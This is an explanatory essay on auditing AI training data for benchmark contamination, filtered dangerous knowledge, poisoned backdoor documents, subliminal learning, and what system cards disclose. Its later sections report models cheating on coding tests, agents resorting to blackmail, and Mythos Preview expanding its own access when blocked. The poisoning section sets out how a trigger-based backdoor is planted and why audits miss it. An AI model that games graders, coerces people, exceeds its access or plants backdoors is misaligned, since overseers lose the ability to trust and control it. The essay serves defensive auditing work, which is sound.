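In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct fixes. The second is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the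 detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

To see how extensive the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that worked. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini could do so when given only a task's ID.

This is a form of extraction, so it can prove that a model trained on a task, but failing to recover a task doesn't prove that the model never trained on it. An evaluator with access to the training data can run an overlap search, which checks whether a test item shares a run of words or code with the corpus. If the search covers the whole corpus, it also finds items that the model trained on but can't recite. OpenAI has GPT-5.2's training data, but its published analysis describes only tests on models.

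An evaluator could use the results of an overlap search to correct a score instead of abandoning the benchmark. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%, and the search finds 200 of the tasks in its training data. If the model solved 190 of those and 210 of the other 300, its score on the clean tasks is 70%. That is only an estimate, because the clean tasks may be harder than the overlapping ones for reasons unrelated to the overlap.

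An overlap search looks for exact wording, so it misses translated and reworded questions. It can also produce false positives. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, takes its paragraphs from Wikipedia, so a search would find them in almost any web corpus, even if the questions and answers weren't there.

Benchmark authors can make the search easier by putting a canary string in every file. They publish the string so that developers can find and discard the marked files, whereas a newspaper would keep its canary secret to catch developers who train on its articles. If a model can complete the string, its training data included some marked text. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that authors put benchmarks behind passwords. Neither measure would have prevented the contamination of SWE-bench Verified, because the original projects contained the fixes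 without any canary. A canary also fails when somebody copies a question into a forum without the string.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. After a further audit, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, which a search of the training data would not have revealed.

Evaluators should check behavioural tests for contamination first, because a model trained on descriptions of such a test, along with commentary on how a well-behaved model should respond, may look safer than it is. Training on the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge will instead make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is wasteful but errs on the side of caution.

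### Dangerous knowledge and how to check that it is gone

Developers usually stop a model from giving dangerous answers by training it to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether it is safer to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the original data and others with text related to biological threats removed.

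The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which was 8.42% of the main corpus. In the second stage, a small classifier judged whether each flagged document was about the unwanted topics. One version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged. The other used the classifier in the last part of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

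The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to fix the test first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. On a version where the models couldn't compare the answers with each other, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

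A second set of models was trained on the unfiltered data and then received "circuit breaking", a treatment that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. These models did about as well as the filtered ones in ordinary tests, but their protection was less resistant to further training. Some additional training on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. Even after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the unwanted biology text, the filtered models held up far better than the alternatives.

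Two models can give the same answers in a test even though one lacks the knowledge and the other only suppresses it. This difference matters most when anyone can download the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model to recover suppressed knowledge. Evaluators who have the weights can try this retraining themselves, without the training data. Each of these retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. But if one attack fails, another might still succeed. A reliable record of what the developer removed from the training data would give evaluators a reason to expect other attacks to fail too.

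Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use a relevant scientific abstract if somebody pasted it into the prompt, and no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The models were small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to make anything. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

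Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pre-training data for harmful content. As of August 2025, according to the same paper, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An auditor with access to the data could test such a claim in several ways:

1. **Check the records.** The auditor could compare the claim with an audit trail of the kind that Ojewale and colleagues propose. The trail would also list any waivers, which matter here because one exempted source could undo the whole filter.
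2. **Run the filter again.** If the developer really applied it, a second run over the final corpus should remove almost nothing.
3. **Plant known examples.** The auditor could add several hundred documents of the unwanted kind to the raw data and count how many get through the filter.
4. **Read what the filter kept.** Experts should concentrate on documents that contained the key terms but passed the classifier, because dangerous text is too rare to find by reading at random.
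5. **Look at every stage.** A filter on web pages does nothing about documents that the developer added later or had another model write.

If the experts in the fourth step read 3,000 randomly chosen documents and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 documents in the corpus are dangerous. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain nearly a million dangerous ones.

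The auditor would have to work confidentially, because the removed documents could show someone with bad intentions what to read. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the documents they removed. A dishonest developer could also show the auditor a clean corpus and train on a different one, a problem that Proof-of-Training-Data is meant to solve.

### Poisoned documents

An outsider can also plant a backdoor in the training data by publishing documents that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to notice the backdoor.

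In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training corpus grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

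The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every model size tested, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Reading a random sample of the corpus would almost never find documents this rare. If a corpus contains *N* documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an auditor reads *n* at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is about

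1 − e^(−250n/N)

The table applies this to three corpora, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document. The first two match the sizes that Souly and colleagues used for their smallest and largest models, and the third is Olmo 3's corpus.

| Corpus | Documents | Chance that a sample of 10,000 includes a poisoned one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million | 19% | 144,000 |
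| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 1% | 3.1 million |
| 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.9 billion | 0.04% | 71 million |

At one minute per document, the sample for the middle row would take one person about 26 years of full-time work to read. That person would also have to recognise a poisoned document on sight. The last row assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a corpus of that size, which the study did not test.

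Software can examine every document. A filter for unnatural text would probably catch the random tokens in this experiment, but it would be less useful against poison written as normal prose. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of it answering harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

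Provenance records give an auditor another way to search for poisoned documents. An attacker may put many of them on one new website, in a burst of edits to Wikipedia, or in the work of one contractor. A record of each document's address, date and supplier would let software look for such clusters. If somebody later discovers the trigger, an auditor with an index of the corpus could find every document containing it in seconds, then use the provenance records to see who supplied them.

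The threat from 250 poisoned examples is uncertain. Producing gibberish is a nuisance, and more complex misbehaviour may require more examples. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, but in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Still, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that the company cannot definitively rule out poisoning.

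### Data that changes how a model behaves

Most worrying behaviour probably arises without an attacker. Anthropic's assessment sorts the possible causes of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct contrary to the developer's intent, by whether someone could spot them in the post-training data. For example, a developer might accidentally reward a model for cheating on coding tests, and the model might then cheat in real work or misbehave more broadly. An auditor who read the training record would have a fair chance of finding the error.

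In tests, some Claude models acting as agents have resorted to blackmail. Anthropic believes that they learned this in pre-training and that post-training failed to suppress it. If that is right, an auditor who saw only the carefully chosen examples from post-training would not find the source of the behavior. Anthropic also describes cases where every example is harmless by itself but the collection is unbalanced. If nearly all the examples that mention chemistry show a refusal, a model may learn to refuse ordinary homework questions. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare totals across the dataset.

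Subliminal learning is a harder case still, because even the totals would look innocent to most readers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure while repeating it:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
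3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model, on what remains.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" far more often than before.

An auditor could read all 10,000 number lists and find no mention of cats. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

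The effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one setting, the share of answers preferring wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as fine-tuning, but only to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. With a different system prompt, again used in both fine-tuning and testing, the share was as high as 97.9%.

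These results make subliminal learning a smaller practical threat than it first appeared, especially for developers who retrain all of a model's weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure this holds for its models, since the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiment still shows that data can be unsafe even when its contents look harmless. The auditor could have recognized the risk only from a record of which model wrote the numbers and what instructions it had received.

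An auditor with access to the teacher could also look for the tokens that carry the signal. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that located it in the tokens where teacher and student would have made different predictions. The effect vanished when the researchers excluded those tokens from training. Making that comparison requires knowing which model was the teacher.

### What system cards disclose

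Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These would be a natural place to describe the training data, but they contain very little about it.

The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has only one sentence on the data's contents, which describes "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The card also credits the model's better behaviour to improvements at several stages of training, including "the composition of our pre-training data". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. If a change in the data contributed to that, other developers and evaluators would want to know what it was, but the card's introduction and data section don't describe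 it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is slightly more specific. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and it mentions deduplication and classification as filtering methods. It doesn't state there what the classifiers were meant to detect. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but extra biology safeguards, so those safeguards can't come from a difference in training data.

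The summaries required by EU law contain more, but AI Accountability Lab's grades mainly reflect what rightholders need. The table compares one of these summaries, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), with what a safety evaluator needs.

| What an evaluator wants to know | What the summary provides |
|---|---|
| Whether test questions were in the data | The latest collection date, 6 August 2026 |
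| Whether a filter removed dangerous knowledge | A general statement that OpenAI filtered for "quality and safety" |
| Where somebody could have planted documents | Common Crawl by name; other sources by type |
| Which models wrote training data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6; other models without names |

The date is the most useful of these entries because it is the only one that would let an outsider check anything. An evaluator who writes new questions after 6 August can be reasonably sure that the original model didn't train on them, although the summary also applies to later releases of Astra.

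Anthropic's risk assessment shows that developers can disclose more without publishing their data. Anthropic says it reviewed its training tasks in advance for ways to cheat and fixed many of them, but missed some and trained on the affected tasks. It also says it hasn't measured how well this review works. These disclosures are more useful to an evaluator than a list of sources because they identify a specific weakness to test for. The public version redacts some passages, which Anthropic plans to show to selected outside reviewers. Those reviewers could reasonably ask to see a sample of the tasks as well.

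### Data with no website behind it

Training increasingly uses material that no crawler fetched, so there is no robots.txt to check. OpenAI used AI-generated text, images, video and audio to train Astra. It says the purposes include instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, and that it uses such data partly to fill gaps where specialised material is scarce.

Auditing model-written training data means auditing the models that wrote it, but auditors soon run out of information about them. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 as a source without specifying the version, and auditors have found a public summary for only one version. OpenAI doesn't name the "specialized internal and third-party models" that also contributed. Each of these models may have trained on the output of older models.

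All four of the problems in this section can pass from one model to another through model-generated training data. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers can write them into practice problems for its successor. If a developer removes dangerous biology from its web data and then has an unfiltered model write biology lessons for training, some of the dangerous knowledge may return. A backdoor or a subliminal preference could pass to the next model in text that looks ordinary. The risks Anthropic assesses include a deliberate version, in which a misaligned model poisons the data used to train later ones. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily to generate data, among other work, but judges the model's overall risk to be very low.

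A useful record of synthetic data would therefore contain at least the exact version of the model that generated the data, the instructions given to the model and the filters applied afterwards. Keeping this record is much easier than recovering the origin of a web page from 2014, because developers run the generating model themselves or buy the output from a supplier who does, and the details could be logged automatically.

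For reinforcement learning, the audit record should include the grading code, the model's attempts and the grades, as well as the tasks. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on the grading as much as on the text of the task. An auditor who saw only a list of coding problems would miss a faulty grader that gave full marks to a model for deleting the tests.

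Anthropic monitors these attempts during training. With Mythos Preview, it saw some cheating like that seen in earlier models, and cases where the model expanded its own access when blocked. It noticed similar behaviour after deployment. Training records can therefore reveal a problem early that a short test before release might miss, but only to people who are allowed to see them.

Contamination can also enter at this stage, because a bug from an open-source project, with its tests, can be used as either a training task or a benchmark question. Developers should check their training tasks for overlap with the benchmarks they report. Searching only web pages for overlap would leave these tasks unchecked.

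### Safety and consent are separate questions

Largely the same records would help a safety evaluator and the newspaper. But no one can judge whether a document is dangerous from whether its owner agreed to its use.

Whether the rights holder permits the use of data and whether the data is safe to train on are separate questions. A virology paper under an open licence is as well documented as training data gets, but a biosecurity filter may still need to remove it. A newspaper may refuse AI crawlers even though its article on waiting lists would teach a model nothing dangerous, though the article could embarrass the patient it names. Someone who plants poisoned pages will set robots.txt to admit every crawler. Occasionally both questions have the same answer, as with the abuse images linked from LAION-5B, which nobody should have collected for any purpose.

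Honouring every refusal therefore does not make a developer's model safe. When reputable sites opt out, an attacker's pages become a larger share of the remaining data, but this may not make the model noticeably less safe. According to Souly and colleagues' results, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

The two purposes also require different access. The newspaper needs only an answer about its own articles. Safety evaluators have to search everything, including the documents the filters removed, and can't publish much of what they find.

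They can even conflict when a developer has to destroy pirated files, as in the Anthropic settlement. If a model trained on such files later showed a dangerous ability or a hidden trigger, investigators would want to search the files for the cause. This is another reason for a court to keep a sealed copy.
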